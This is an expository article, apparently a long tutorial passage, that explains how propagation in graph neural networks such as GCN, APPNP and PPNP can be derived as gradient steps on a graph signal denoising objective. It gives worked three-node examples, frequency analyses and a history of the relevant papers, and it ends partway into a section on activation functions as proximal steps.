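# Message passing in graph neural networks read as gradient steps for graph signal denoising, and what the reading explains

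## What are graph signals, message passing and unrolled optimisation?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that come as a network, such as papers linked by citations or atoms linked by bonds. It computes a list of numbers for every node and revises the lists over several layers. Each layer mixes the numbers at a node with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. Signal processing has a similar, older method for cleaning up noisy measurements at the nodes of a network. It makes repeated small corrections to find values that stay close to the measurements but differ little between neighbours. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, proved that the mixing steps of several well-known graph neural networks match such corrections, some exactly and some approximately. The denoising reading is the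 claim, which follows from this work, that message passing optimises a denoising objective. How much this explains about a trained network is a harder question, and stating it properly requires some definitions.

### Graphs, signals and smoothness

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Cora, a citation network, is a standard test case and one of the datasets used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016). Its nodes are 2,708 documents, and its edges are 5,429 citation links. Each document has a vector of 1,433 word features and belongs to one of seven subject classes. The task is to predict the class of every document from 20 labelled examples per class. This is semi-supervised learning because labels are scarce, while features and links are available for all nodes.

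A graph signal attaches a number, or a vector of numbers, to each node. With n nodes and d numbers per node, the signal is a matrix with n rows and d columns. Examples on Cora include the word features, the output of any layer of a network that runs on the dataset, and the class labels when written as numbers.

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I gives every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that its own features are combined with its neighbours'. Let dᵢ be the number of edges at node i, including the self-loop. The normalised adjacency matrix Ã has the entry 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for each pair of nodes i and j joined by an edge, 1/dᵢ on the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere. This scaling keeps nodes with many edges from dominating the others. Kipf and Welling added the self-loops for numerical stability. The operator they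 first derived has eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so multiplying by it repeatedly can make values explode or vanish. They replaced it with Ã, whose largest eigenvalue is 1.

From Ã comes the graph Laplacian, L = I − Ã, and from the Laplacian a measure of how rough a signal F is, the Dirichlet energy:

tr(FᵀLF) = the sum over all edges of ‖Fᵢ/√dᵢ − Fⱼ/√dⱼ‖²

Here Fᵢ is the row of F for node i, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For example, if three papers form a row, with the middle one linked to the other two, their degrees with self-loops are 2, 3 and 2. The energy is about 0.03 for the signal (1, 1, 1), 1 for (1, 0, −1), and about 3.3 for (1, −1, 1), which changes sign across both edges. The constant signal's energy is slightly above zero because, with the degree scaling, the energy is zero exactly when each node's value is proportional to √dᵢ.

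The eigenvalues of L are the graph frequencies. In the three-paper example they are 0, 1/2 and 7/6. The eigenvector for 0 has the same sign at all three nodes, the one for 1/2 is positive at one end, zero in the middle and negative at the other end, and the one for 7/6 changes sign across every edge. Low frequencies therefore correspond to patterns that vary slowly over the graph, and high frequencies to patterns that change sharply between neighbours. Di Giovanni, Rowbottom and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding convolution on graphs via energies*, write the Dirichlet energy as a sum over frequencies of each eigenvalue times the squared size of the signal's component at that frequency. Their Laplacian leaves out the self-loops, which changes the numbers but not the idea. A process that shrinks the high-frequency components faster than the low ones, called a low-pass filter, lowers the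 energy relative to the size of the signal.

Whether smoothing helps depends on the labels. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label, as when papers on one subject cite each other. Heterophily is the opposite tendency. On a heterophilic graph, the labels form a high-energy signal. The clearest case is a bipartite graph, where every edge runs between two groups of nodes and the highest-frequency eigenvector separates the groups. A method that removes high frequencies would remove the information the classifier needs in that case.

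### What a layer computes

In the general message-passing scheme, a node's new features are a function of its current features and a summary of its neighbours' features that does not depend on the neighbours' order. Ma and colleagues split a layer into two parts. The feature transformation applies learned weights to each node's features separately. The propagation step, which they call feature aggregation, then mixes the results along the edges.

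The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling has the layer

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Ã H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

where H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the node features at layer l, starting from the input features X. The matrix W⁽ˡ⁾ does the feature transformation; training sets its entries. Multiplication by Ã is the propagation step. The activation function σ acts on each number separately, and a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kipf and Welling used two such layers for most of their experiments, so a document's predicted class depends only on documents at most two links away.

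Adding layers widens this range but brings over-smoothing, in which node features converge to values that no longer tell nodes apart. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, explained the trouble through random walks. In a GCN with k layers, the influence of one node on another is roughly proportional to the chance that a walker who starts at one and follows random edges for k steps ends at the other. As k grows, that chance depends less and less on the starting point. Their remedy came from personalised PageRank, a variant of the web-ranking method in which the walker jumps back to the start with a fixed probability α at each step. The resulting network, APPNP, transforms features first and propagates afterwards:

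H⁽⁰⁾ = f(X), and then H⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α) Ã H⁽ᵏ⁾ + α H⁽⁰⁾

The function f is an ordinary neural network that scores one node at a time for each class. Every later step blends the neighbours' current scores with the node's original ones, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The propagation has no trained parameters, but training f takes its effect into account. With more steps, the scores before the softmax converge to α(I − (1 − α)Ã)⁻¹H⁽⁰⁾. A PPNP computes this limit directly, which requires a full n × n matrix, and it ran out of memory on Pubmed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes. Over 100 runs on a version of Cora, APPNP averaged 85.1% accuracy, against 83.4% for a carefully tuned GCN.

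The denoising interpretation came after both designs. Klicpera and colleagues started from PageRank, and Kipf and Welling started from filters on graph frequencies, which they simplified to a single multiplication by Ã.

### The denoising objective and its origin

Let S be a noisy input signal and F a candidate for the clean one. The denoising objective is

‖F − S‖² + c·tr(FᵀLF)

and the task is to find the F that makes it smallest. The first term is the fidelity term, the total squared distance between the candidate and the input, and it grows as F moves away from the data. The second term is the Dirichlet energy of F, which grows when neighbours disagree. The smoothing weight c, a positive number, sets the exchange rate between them. With c close to zero the best F is nearly S itself. With c very large, the best F keeps only what is common to a connected region of the graph. The α of APPNP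 corresponds to 1/(1+c), as the derivation in the next section makes plain, so an α of 0.1 means a smoothing weight of 9.

The objective predates the networks and comes from semi-supervised learning, in particular from *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, NIPS proceedings, 2004). Zhou and colleagues started with a set of points, a few of them labelled, and built a graph by giving each pair of points an edge weight that falls with distance. Their matrix of initial labels has a 1 for each labelled point's known class and zeros elsewhere. In every round of their algorithm, a point's new class scores are a weighted sum of its neighbours' scores plus a share of its initial label, and the rounds continue until the scores converge. This is the APPNP iteration with labels in place of network outputs and a graph without self-loops. In their paper, α weights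 the neighbours instead of the initial labels. They fixed it at 0.99 in their experiments, which corresponds to an α of 0.01 and a c of 99 in the notation used here.

Zhou and colleagues then showed that the scores the algorithm converges to minimise a cost with a smoothness term and a fitting term. They tested the method on 3,874 images of handwritten digits and 3,970 newsgroup posts. On the digits, it had clearly lower error than a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. In a small experiment on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, they used the output of a support vector machine as the initial labels and found that smoothing corrected the points it had misclassified. This is very close to APPNP, in which Klicpera and colleagues, fourteen years later, replaced the support vector machine with a neural network and trained it by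 passing gradients back through the smoothing steps.

A year after the first paper, Zhou and Schölkopf generalised its objective in *Regularization on Discrete Spaces*. They defined a gradient for functions on graphs, which measures the change across each edge, and used it to build a family of roughness measures with an exponent p. For p = 2 the measure is the Dirichlet energy, and their problem is the denoising objective above with c = 1/μ, where μ is their weight on the fitting term. For p = 1 they knew of no closed-form solution, and their iteration recomputes the edge weights from the current signal at every step.

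Kipf and Welling opened their GCN paper with the older practice of adding a Laplacian term to the training loss, which they decided against. The term assumes that linked nodes are likely to share a label, but they pointed out that an edge may carry information other than similarity. On the denoising reading, the same term reappears in the network's forward computation. If that reading is right, dropping the term from the loss did not remove the assumption from the model, unless the learned weights can undo it.

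### Gradient descent, and algorithms turned into networks

Gradient descent minimises a smooth function by repeatedly computing the gradient, which points in the direction of fastest increase, and moving a little way in the opposite direction. The step size is the number that multiplies the gradient to set the length of each move. For the function (x − 3)², starting at x = 0, a step size of 0.25 gives 1.5, then 2.25, and continues towards 3. A step size of 0.5 reaches 3 in one step. With a step size of 1, x alternates between 6 and 0, and with anything larger it moves further from 3 with each step. Some objectives include a constraint or a term with a kink, where the gradient does not exist. A proximal step handles these by taking a gradient step on the smooth part and then applying a simple correction for the rest.

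In machine learning, gradient descent normally means training, but it can also be used for inference. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on networks built from algorithms, distinguishes the two uses of optimisation. Learning adjusts a model's weights, usually once, to fit a dataset, while inference solves a new problem for every input and outputs the solution. The denoising reading concerns inference, because its gradient steps change node features while the weights stay fixed. Step size matters for networks with few layers because, according to the tutorial, it affects the answer when an algorithm stops after a fixed number of steps, though it often has no effect if the algorithm runs until it converges.

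Unrolling means taking a fixed number of steps of an iterative algorithm, making each step a layer of a network, and learning some of the algorithm's parameters from data. The first well-known case is due to Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. Sparse coding represents an input y, say a patch of an image, as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary B. The code z lists how much of each pattern to use, and the best code minimises

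½‖y − Bz‖² + ρ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, a penalty that drives most entries to exactly zero. The iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves this by proximal steps. It takes a gradient step on the squared error, then moves every entry of z towards zero by a fixed threshold and sets to zero any entry smaller than the threshold. Collecting terms, one can write the whole step as

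z ← h(W₁y + W₂z)

where h is the shrinking operation and B determines both W₁ and W₂. This has the form of a neural network layer, with two linear maps and a simple non-linear function.

Gregor and LeCun cut the algorithm off after a few steps and, instead of computing W₁, W₂ and the thresholds from B, learned them from examples of inputs paired with the best codes that a conventional solver had found. They called the result Learned ISTA, or LISTA. They wanted speed, because even an accelerated version of ISTA can need several dozen iterations, too many for real-time image recognition. In a later review, *Algorithm Unrolling*, Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) reported that LISTA was around 20 times faster than accelerated ISTA at the same level of performance. However, Gregor and LeCun warned that nothing guarantees that the trained network would approach the true optimum if it ran for more steps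 than it had in training. A LISTA step has the same form as an ISTA step, but after training it need not be a step on the sparse coding objective, as every ISTA step is.

### Two senses of "interpretable"

Unrolling soon attracted interest for interpretability as well as speed. Monga and colleagues present it as a way to make neural networks easier to understand. They argue that a generic network has so many parameters that nobody can tell by inspection what it has learned or what any one parameter is for. An unrolled network takes its structure from an algorithm whose every step has a known purpose, so one can interpret the trained network as that algorithm with better-tuned parameters.

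In this literature, "interpretable" has a precise and rather modest meaning. *Lightweight Transformer for EEG Classification via Balanced Signed Graph Algorithm Unrolling* (Yao, Eftekhar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a network for recognising epilepsy from brain recordings, explains in a footnote that "each neural layer corresponds to an iteration of an optimization algorithm" that minimises a mathematically defined objective. This is a property of the architecture, so one can check it before training.

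The more demanding sense, which most people have in mind, is knowing why a trained network gave the answer it gave. Monga and colleagues appeal to something like it when they motivate their subject with medicine and self-driving cars, where engineers must find out how a system can fail. Understanding a network in the modest sense does not by itself explain its answers. For example, knowing that APPNP performs denoising steps tells us that a paper's predicted class is a compromise between its own scores and those of the papers around it, but not which words in the abstract produced the scores, since that is still hidden in f.

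Shlezinger and colleagues are more guarded than the earlier review. They say that how much of the original algorithm survives training depends on what training can change. If only the step sizes are learned, the algorithm stays intact. If each layer can learn its own version of the objective, as in LISTA-type networks, the interpretability is "structural here rather than global", meaning that each layer still looks like an optimisation step, but the layers together may not solve any single problem. If small neural networks replace the steps themselves, the result mostly just resembles the original algorithm.

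### Identity, design and description

The statement that a graph neural network "is" a denoising algorithm can therefore mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The reading of message passing as gradient descent can be an identity, meaning that the formula for a propagation step equals the formula for a gradient step on a stated objective. We can check this with algebra, and the result holds for random weights as well as trained ones. Ma and colleagues prove theorems of this kind.

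Unrolled optimisation can be used to design networks. The designer writes down an objective that suits the data, chooses an algorithm to minimise it and unrolls the algorithm into layers, as Yao and colleagues did. The practical test is whether the resulting networks are accurate and efficient, and whether their parts keep the meaning the designer gave them.

The reading can also be a claim about trained networks, that a network with its final weights lowers the denoising objective on real inputs and that this explains its outputs. No derivation can establish that, because it depends on what training did to the weights. Kipf and Welling trained their network to reduce classification error on the labelled nodes, 140 of them in Cora, and no term in that loss penalises a high value of the denoising objective. The identity is also weaker for a whole GCN than for one of its layers. As Ma and colleagues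 describe it, a GCN with K layers addresses K denoising problems in a row, each with a new input signal that the learned weights and activation function produce from the previous solution.

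## How does a propagation step come out of a gradient step?

The squared distance ‖F − S‖² contributes 2(F − S) to the gradient of the denoising objective, and the weighted Dirichlet energy c·tr(FᵀLF) contributes 2cLF because L is symmetric. Ma and colleagues obtain three propagation schemes from this gradient. Setting it to zero gives PPNP, repeated gradient descent steps of one particular size give APPNP, and a single longer step gives the propagation in a GCN layer.

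Suppose a classifier scores the row of three papers from the Dirichlet energy example on some subject, giving the first paper 1 and the other two 0, so that S = (1, 0, 0). Let c = 1, which makes α = 1/2. The rows of Ã are (0.500, 0.408, 0), (0.408, 0.333, 0.408) and (0, 0.408, 0.500), and its eigenvalues are 1, 1/2 and −1/6. Since L = I − Ã, the corresponding graph frequencies are 0, 1/2 and 7/6. At F = S the fidelity term is zero and the energy is 0.5, so the objective starts at 0.500.

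### The exact solution is PPNP

The objective is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, and the gradient is zero there:

F − S + cLF = 0, or (I + cL)F = S

The matrix I + cL has the eigenvalues 1 + cλ, where λ runs over the graph frequencies. No frequency is negative, so none of these eigenvalues is below 1 and the matrix has an inverse. The minimiser is therefore

F* = (I + cL)⁻¹S

To compare this with PPNP, replace L by I − Ã and take out a factor of 1 + c:

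I + cL = (1 + c)I − cÃ = (1 + c)·(I − c/(1+c)·Ã)

Since α = 1/(1+c), the fraction c/(1+c) is 1 − α, and the minimiser becomes

F* = α(I − (1 − α)Ã)⁻¹S

This is the PPNP formula, with the neural network's output f(X) as the noisy signal S. Solving α = 1/(1+c) for c gives c = 1/α − 1. The derivation is exact and holds for any graph and any f.

In the example, F* is (0.718, 0.188, 0.051). The first paper's score falls by more than a quarter, the second's rises, and the third's, two links away, rises slightly. The objective at this point is 0.2821, of which 0.118 is distance from the input and 0.164 is roughness.

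The zero-gradient condition also rearranges into

F* = αS + (1 − α)ÃF*

so at the minimiser every node's value is a blend of its own input and a weighted sum of the solution at and around it. For the first paper, half of 1 plus half of (0.5 × 0.718 + 0.408 × 0.188) is indeed 0.718. The formula suggests a way of finding F* without inverting a matrix, which is to put a guess in on the right, take what comes out on the left as the next guess, and repeat. That procedure is APPNP, and it is also gradient descent.

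### Repeated gradient steps give APPNP

A gradient step with step size b replaces F by

F − b·(2(F − S) + 2cLF)

Writing L as I − Ã and collecting terms turns this into

(1 − 2b − 2bc)F + 2bS + 2bcÃF

The three terms are the node's current features, its original input, and the propagated features. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks*, point out that all three are familiar parts of network design: a residual connection to the layer before, a residual connection to the input, and neighbourhood aggregation. APPNP has no connection of the first kind. To match it, the step size has to make the first coefficient vanish, which requires 2b(1 + c) = 1, or b = 1/(2+2c). Then 2b equals 1/(1+c) = α, and 2bc equals c/(1+c) = 1 − α, which leaves

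F⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α)ÃF⁽ᵏ⁾ + αS

With F⁽⁰⁾ = S, this iteration is exactly APPNP, and each gradient step is one propagation step. A shorter step would keep some of the current features and give a different network for the same objective.

The step size is also small enough to guarantee convergence. Gradient descent on a quadratic objective converges when the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The curvature of this objective at frequency λ is 2(1 + cλ), and no graph frequency exceeds 2, so any step size below 1/(1+2c) works. APPNP's step size, 1/(2+2c), is always below that bound, so APPNP approaches the minimiser on every graph and for every c, and the objective falls at each step until it reaches its minimum.

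| Signal | Values at the three papers | Fidelity term | Smoothness term | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input S | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| After one step | (0.750, 0.204, 0) | 0.104 | 0.184 | 0.2882 |
| After two steps | (0.729, 0.187, 0.042) | 0.110 | 0.172 | 0.2824 |
| After three steps | (0.720, 0.189, 0.049) | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.2821 |
| Minimiser F* | (0.718, 0.188, 0.051) | 0.118 | 0.164 | 0.2821 |

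The first step achieves 97% of the total reduction, even though the third paper's score is still zero, because information travels only one link per step. Later steps mostly give up a little fidelity for a little more smoothness.

Other papers write the step size for the same iteration differently. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks*, write it as α/2, which equals 1/(2+2c). Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *ASGNN*, give 1/2, because they weight the two terms of the objective by α and 1 − α instead of 1 and c. This multiplies the objective above by α, which leaves the minimiser unchanged but also multiplies the gradient by α, so the step size has to be divided by α to produce the same step.

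### One step from the input gives the GCN propagation

The derivation for a GCN depends on where the step starts. At F = S the candidate equals the input, the fidelity term is at its lowest, and its gradient 2(F − S) is zero. Only the smoothness term has any pull, and a step of size b gives

S − 2bcLS = (1 − 2bc)S + 2bcÃS

With b = 1/(2c), the first term is zero and the step gives ÃS. This is the propagation in a GCN layer when S is the layer's transformed features H⁽ˡ⁾W⁽ˡ⁾. In the example, ÃS = (0.500, 0.408, 0), so the first paper's score falls by half in one step. The APPNP step with c = 1 averages ÃS with S, so the score falls by only a quarter.

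This correspondence is as exact as the one for APPNP, but it does not determine the smoothing weight c. Multiplication by Ã is a gradient step for any positive c if the step size is 1/(2c), for example 1/2 for c = 1 or 1/18 for c = 9. The layer formula in PPNP and APPNP fixes c, whereas a GCN layer fixes only the product of c and the step size. Liu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by leaving out the fidelity term and describing the propagation as one step of size 1/2 on tr(FᵀLF) alone. Both descriptions are correct, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer the one that includes fidelity to the input. The step size 1/(2c) is also larger than APPNP's for the same c, and being a gradient step does not guarantee that it lowers the full objective.

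Two other derivations lead to the same propagation. *Interpreting and Unifying Graph Neural Networks with An Optimization Framework* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the exact solution at c = 1, (I + L)⁻¹S, and expands the inverse as the series I − L + L² − …. Keeping only the first two terms gives I − L, which is Ã. *Graph Optimized Convolutional Networks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) takes one step of the APPNP iteration with equal weights on a graph without self-loops. The step gives ½(I + Â)S, where Â is the normalised adjacency matrix of that graph. Apart from the factor of ½, this is the operator Kipf and Welling derived before replacing it with Ã.

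### What the steps do to each graph frequency

All these operations are linear, and all of them treat each graph frequency separately. If v is an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue λ, then (I + cL)v = (1 + cλ)v, so the inverse divides v by 1 + cλ. The minimiser is therefore the input signal with its component at every frequency λ multiplied by

1/(1 + cλ)

PPNP is a low-pass filter because its factor is 1 at frequency zero and falls as λ rises. Multiplying by Ã scales the component at frequency λ by 1 − λ, so an APPNP step changes that component's factor from g to α + (1 − α)(1 − λ)g, starting from g = 1.

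In the example, S splits into (0.286, 0.350, 0.286) at frequency 0, (0.5, 0, −0.5) at frequency 1/2, and (0.214, −0.350, 0.214) at frequency 7/6. Each operation multiplies these three parts by the following factors.

| Operation | λ = 0 | λ = 1/2 | λ = 7/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication by Ã (GCN) | 1 | 0.500 | −0.167 |
| Ten multiplications by Ã | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| One APPNP step | 1 | 0.750 | 0.417 |
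| Two APPNP steps | 1 | 0.688 | 0.465 |
| Exact minimiser (PPNP) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.462 |

Adding up the three parts with the factors in the last row gives (0.718, 0.188, 0.051) again.

The table also shows that a GCN propagation, the truncated series of Zhu and colleagues, approximates the solution at c = 1 well only for low frequencies, where 1 − λ is close to 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1/2 it gives 0.500 instead of 0.667. At λ = 7/6 it has the wrong sign, so it inverts the sharpest pattern on the graph, which the minimiser would only have weakened. More terms of the series would improve the approximation below λ = 1 and worsen it above λ = 1, where the series diverges.

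### Two limits, and what α means

With more steps, APPNP and repeated multiplication by Ã go to different places. In APPNP the gap between the current factor and 1/(1 + cλ) shrinks by (1 − α)(1 − λ) at every step, so the output approaches the minimiser. Repeated multiplication gives the factor (1 − λ)ᴷ after K steps. With self-loops on a connected graph, 1 − λ lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every frequency except zero, and everything but the lowest frequency dies away. (The self-loops are necessary here. Without them the three papers form a bipartite graph, whose highest frequency is exactly 2, and repeated multiplication would flip back and forth for ever between two signals.)

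For S = (1, 0, 0), repeated multiplication converges to (0.286, 0.350, 0.286), where each value is proportional to the square root of the paper's degree. S = (0, 0, 1), with the score at the other end of the row, gives the same limit, so we cannot tell from the limit which paper the classifier had picked out. The APPNP limits for the two inputs are mirror images, (0.718, 0.188, 0.051) and (0.051, 0.188, 0.718).

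The difference comes from the two objectives. Zhu and colleagues assign repeated propagation the objective tr(FᵀLF), with no fidelity term. They apply it to SGC, a GCN without activation functions and with its weight matrices merged into one, so that its output is ÃᴷXW. Every signal proportional to the square roots of the degrees minimizes this objective, with a value of zero, so the solution is not unique. The input S affects the outcome only as the starting point of the descent, which ends at the minimizer nearest to S. The denoising objective also penalizes distance from S, so the input continues to affect the result however many steps the network takes.

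In the denoising reading, the return-to-input term αS in APPNP comes from the gradient of the fidelity term ‖F − S‖², and it disappears if that term is deleted. No frequency is lost entirely, because 1/(1 + cλ) cannot fall below 1/(1 + 2c), which is about 5% for α = 0.1.

Klicpera and colleagues had already explained the benefit by saying that their walker keeps going back to its starting node, and the two explanations are equivalent. Expanding the inverse in the PPNP formula gives

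F* = α·(S + (1 − α)ÃS + (1 − α)²Ã²S + …)

so the solution is a weighted average of the input after zero, one, two and more propagation steps. The average number of steps under these weights is (1 − α)/α, which is c. The smoothing weight in the objective is thus also the mean length of the random walk before it restarts. With α = 0.1, the walks average nine steps.

The objective also gives α a meaning that does not involve walks. As Ma and colleagues point out, a smaller α puts more weight on a smooth output. The derivation does not supply a good value for α, however. Klicpera and colleagues chose α by accuracy on validation data. They found that the best value differed between datasets but typically lay between 0.05 and 0.2, which corresponds to c from 19 down to 4. They used 0.1 for three citation graphs and 0.2 for a co-author graph, whose structure is different.

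Their experiments on depth agree with the two limits. With α set to zero, which leaves only multiplication by Ã, accuracy collapsed as they added propagation steps. With α = 0.1, it rose and then levelled off at the accuracy of PPNP. Zhu and colleagues later saw the same pattern on three datasets. As depth increased, GCN's accuracy collapsed, SGC's fell more slowly, and APPNP's held steady.

Ten steps of APPNP were enough in practice, though they do not finish the optimisation. At α = 0.1, the minimiser keeps 69% of a component with frequency 0.05, while ten steps keep 75%. Still, the accuracy of ten-step APPNP and exact PPNP differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on the two graphs small enough to run both. A prediction is correct as long as the right class has the highest score, so the scores can be somewhat off without changing the result.

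Another experiment in the same paper is close to a direct test of propagation as denoising. Klicpera and colleagues trained the network f on node features alone and used propagation only when making predictions. On most datasets, accuracy was not much lower than with full training and clearly higher than without propagation. Since f was trained without the smoothing steps, the gain must come from what those steps do to an ordinary classifier's scores. Linked nodes in these graphs tend to share a class, so making neighbours' scores more similar removes errors.

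### Changing the objective instead of the layer

Once a layer corresponds to an objective, one can change the objective and derive the matching layer. Ma et al. and Zhu et al. each built a general framework on this idea, but they generalised different terms of the objective.

Ma and colleagues keep the term ‖F − S‖² and replace the smoothness term with any function that expresses a prior belief about the signal. Two existing remedies for over-smoothing fit this scheme. PairNorm, a normalisation step for deep networks, corresponds to rewarding similarity between linked nodes and dissimilarity between unlinked ones. DropEdge, which deletes random edges during training, corresponds to a Dirichlet energy in which each edge has weight 1 or 0. For attention networks, they let the smoothing weight vary by node, but the match is looser.

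Zhu and colleagues keep the smoothness term and generalise the fitting term. In the notation used here, their objective is

ζ‖F₁F − F₂S‖² + c·tr(FᵀLF)

where ζ is a number from 0 to 1, and F₁ and F₂ are matrices that filter the candidate and the input before the comparison. Each can be the identity, which passes everything, Ã, which favours low frequencies, or L, which favours high ones. With ζ = 0 the objective is the one for SGC. With ζ = 1 and both filters equal to the identity, it is the denoising objective, and its solution is PPNP.

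Zhu and colleagues also place two deeper networks, JKNet and DAGNN, in the scheme. Both combine the results of many propagation steps with learned weights. Zhu and colleagues assign DAGNN the ordinary denoising objective and JKNet the same objective with ÃS in place of S. These correspondences are much weaker than the one for PPNP. The solution of either objective is a sum over propagation steps whose weights shrink by the constant factor c/(1+c) from each step to the next, and only c can be adjusted. DAGNN learns a separate weight for every step, so training could put most of the weight on the fifth step, which no value of c can reproduce. The proofs also need the simplifying assumption that all nodes share the same weights. Zhu and colleagues say that the match is approximate, but their summary table lists it alongside the exact ones.

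The framework's more useful product is a pair of new networks, GNN-LF and GNN-HF. Both start from the observation that the ordinary fidelity term penalises departures from the input equally at all frequencies. If some of the input is noise, one may want to hold on to certain frequencies more tightly than others. GNN-LF uses the fitting term

‖(μI + (1 − μ)Ã)^½ (F − S)‖², with μ at least 1/2 and below 1

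which weights the error at frequency λ by 1 − (1 − μ)λ, so that errors at high frequencies cost less. GNN-HF uses

‖(I + βL)^½ (F − S)‖², with β above zero

which weights the error by 1 + βλ, so that errors at high frequencies cost more. Setting the gradient to zero, as for PPNP, gives the factor by which each network scales a component at frequency λ:

GNN-LF: (1 − (1 − μ)λ) / (1 − (1 − μ)λ + cλ)

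GNN-HF: (1 + βλ) / (1 + βλ + cλ)

Setting μ = 1 in GNN-LF or β = 0 in GNN-HF recovers 1/(1 + cλ). In the three-paper example with c = 1, the minimiser of the ordinary objective keeps 0.667 and 0.462 of the two higher frequencies. GNN-LF with μ = 1/2 keeps 0.600 and 0.263, and GNN-HF with β = 1 keeps 0.750 and 0.650. The first paper's final score is 0.642 with GNN-LF, 0.718 with PPNP and 0.800 with GNN-HF.

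The "high-pass filtering" in GNN-HF's name refers only to the filter inside the fitting term. For every positive c and β, the factor for the whole network still falls as λ rises, so the network remains a low-pass filter, though a gentler one than PPNP, and does not amplify differences between neighbours.

GNN-LF and GNN-HF each have an exact version, which uses a matrix inverse, and an iterative version. The iterative versions are again gradient descent, with the step size that cancels the current features, which is 1/(2 + 2β + 2c) for GNN-HF. Like APPNP, the resulting GNN-HF layer adds back the input, but it also adds the input's high-frequency part, LS. GNN-LF adds ÃS instead of LS.

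Zhu and colleagues tested the networks on six datasets, with 20 training labels per class and ten runs for each dataset. On Cora, a GCN reached 82.4% accuracy and APPNP 83.3%, compared with 83.7% for the exact GNN-LF and 84.0% for the exact GNN-HF. The largest gain over APPNP was on Wiki-CS, a graph of computer science articles from Wikipedia, where GNN-LF scored 75.5% and APPNP 74.3%. On Citeseer, SGC came second at 72.2%, a tenth of a point behind the exact GNN-HF and ahead of the other three new networks, although the paper says the new networks took first and second place on every dataset. The gains are small throughout, and the new networks have one more setting to tune than APPNP. The results show that changing the objective can produce a working network. They are weaker evidence that the objective suits the data, since neither the low-frequency nor the high-frequency version was consistently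 better.

### Who found what

Zhou and colleagues had the mathematics in 2004, well before the phrase "graph signal denoising" was associated with graph neural networks. In April 2019, six months after the APPNP paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote down the same objective for the features inside a GCN, gave its exact solution, and called the GCN update "a very approximate solution" to it. They used this result to motivate a network that also optimises the graph, and did not present it as a general account of other networks.

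Fu, Hou and colleagues made the general claim in June 2020 in *Understanding Graph Neural Networks from Graph Signal Denoising Perspectives*. They pose a constrained problem, which is to find the smoothest signal within a fixed squared distance ε of the input. The solution is the PPNP formula on a graph without self-loops. (Their α, like that of Jiang and colleagues, is 1 − α here.) In this version, c can be interpreted in terms of noise, since anyone who expects more noise in the input will allow a larger distance, which means a larger c. In the three-paper example, c = 1 corresponds to ε = 0.118.

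Fu and colleagues then prove that a GCN layer is a first-order polynomial approximation to this solution and that K-step SGC is a Kth-order one. However, SGC's coefficients differ from those of the solution's own series, and the approximation does not improve as K grows, because SGC's output approaches the lowest-frequency component rather than the minimiser.

They also offer an explanation for why it helps to replace I + Â with Ã, as Kipf and Welling did. On their account, I + Â corresponds to the extreme setting where only smoothness counts and fidelity to the input is ignored, and Ã restores a moderate balance between the two. They added random noise to the features of Cora and Citeseer and found that Ã reduced it significantly while I + Â did not. Part of this difference may come from scale. I + Â doubles the lowest-frequency component and can only increase the expected squared size of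 independent noise. Multiplying the operator by one half would leave that component unchanged and cut the expected squared size of the input noise by at least half.

Ma and colleagues, whose paper first appeared later in 2020 and was published in 2021, contributed the gradient steps with their exact step sizes. Earlier papers had said that a propagation scheme approximates the solution, and giving the step size turns that claim into an equation readers can check. Zhu and colleagues developed their framework in parallel. Zhang and colleagues credit them, along with Pan and co-authors and Yang and co-authors in the same year, with the insight that message passing layers are gradient steps on an energy, and credit Ma and colleagues with interpreting these steps as denoising. Later work continued to vary the terms. *Beyond Graph Convolutional Network* (2023) replaces the squared distance with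 an inner product between a layer's output and its transformed input, and derives different networks from different regularisers.

Zhang and Zhao objected that the derivations of 2020 and 2021 isolate one propagation step and treat everything else in the layer as given. The objection applies to most of the results above, but it matters little for PPNP, APPNP and SGC, because nothing comes between their propagation steps. Zhang and Zhao show that each of these three models, taken as a whole, solves a single denoising problem, PPNP exactly and the other two by unrolled gradient descent. In a GCN, a learned weight matrix and an activation function come between propagation steps, and the gradient of ‖F − S‖² + c·tr(FᵀLF) contains neither.

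## How do activation functions and learned weight matrices fit in?

Zhang and Zhao believed that leaving out the weight matrices and activation functions led to wrong conclusions about deep networks. They keep gradient descent but change the objective, so that a constraint on the signal produces the activation function and learned measures of distance produce the weight matrices. Yang, Liu and colleagues had used both ideas the year before, in *Graph Neural Networks Inspired by Classical Iterative Algorithms* (2021), to describe a new family of networks. Zhang and Zhao applied them to existing networks.

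### ReLU as a proximal step

The correction that completes a proximal step is called the proximal operator. For a penalty φ, it moves a point u to

prox(u) = the y that minimises φ(y) + ½‖y − u‖²

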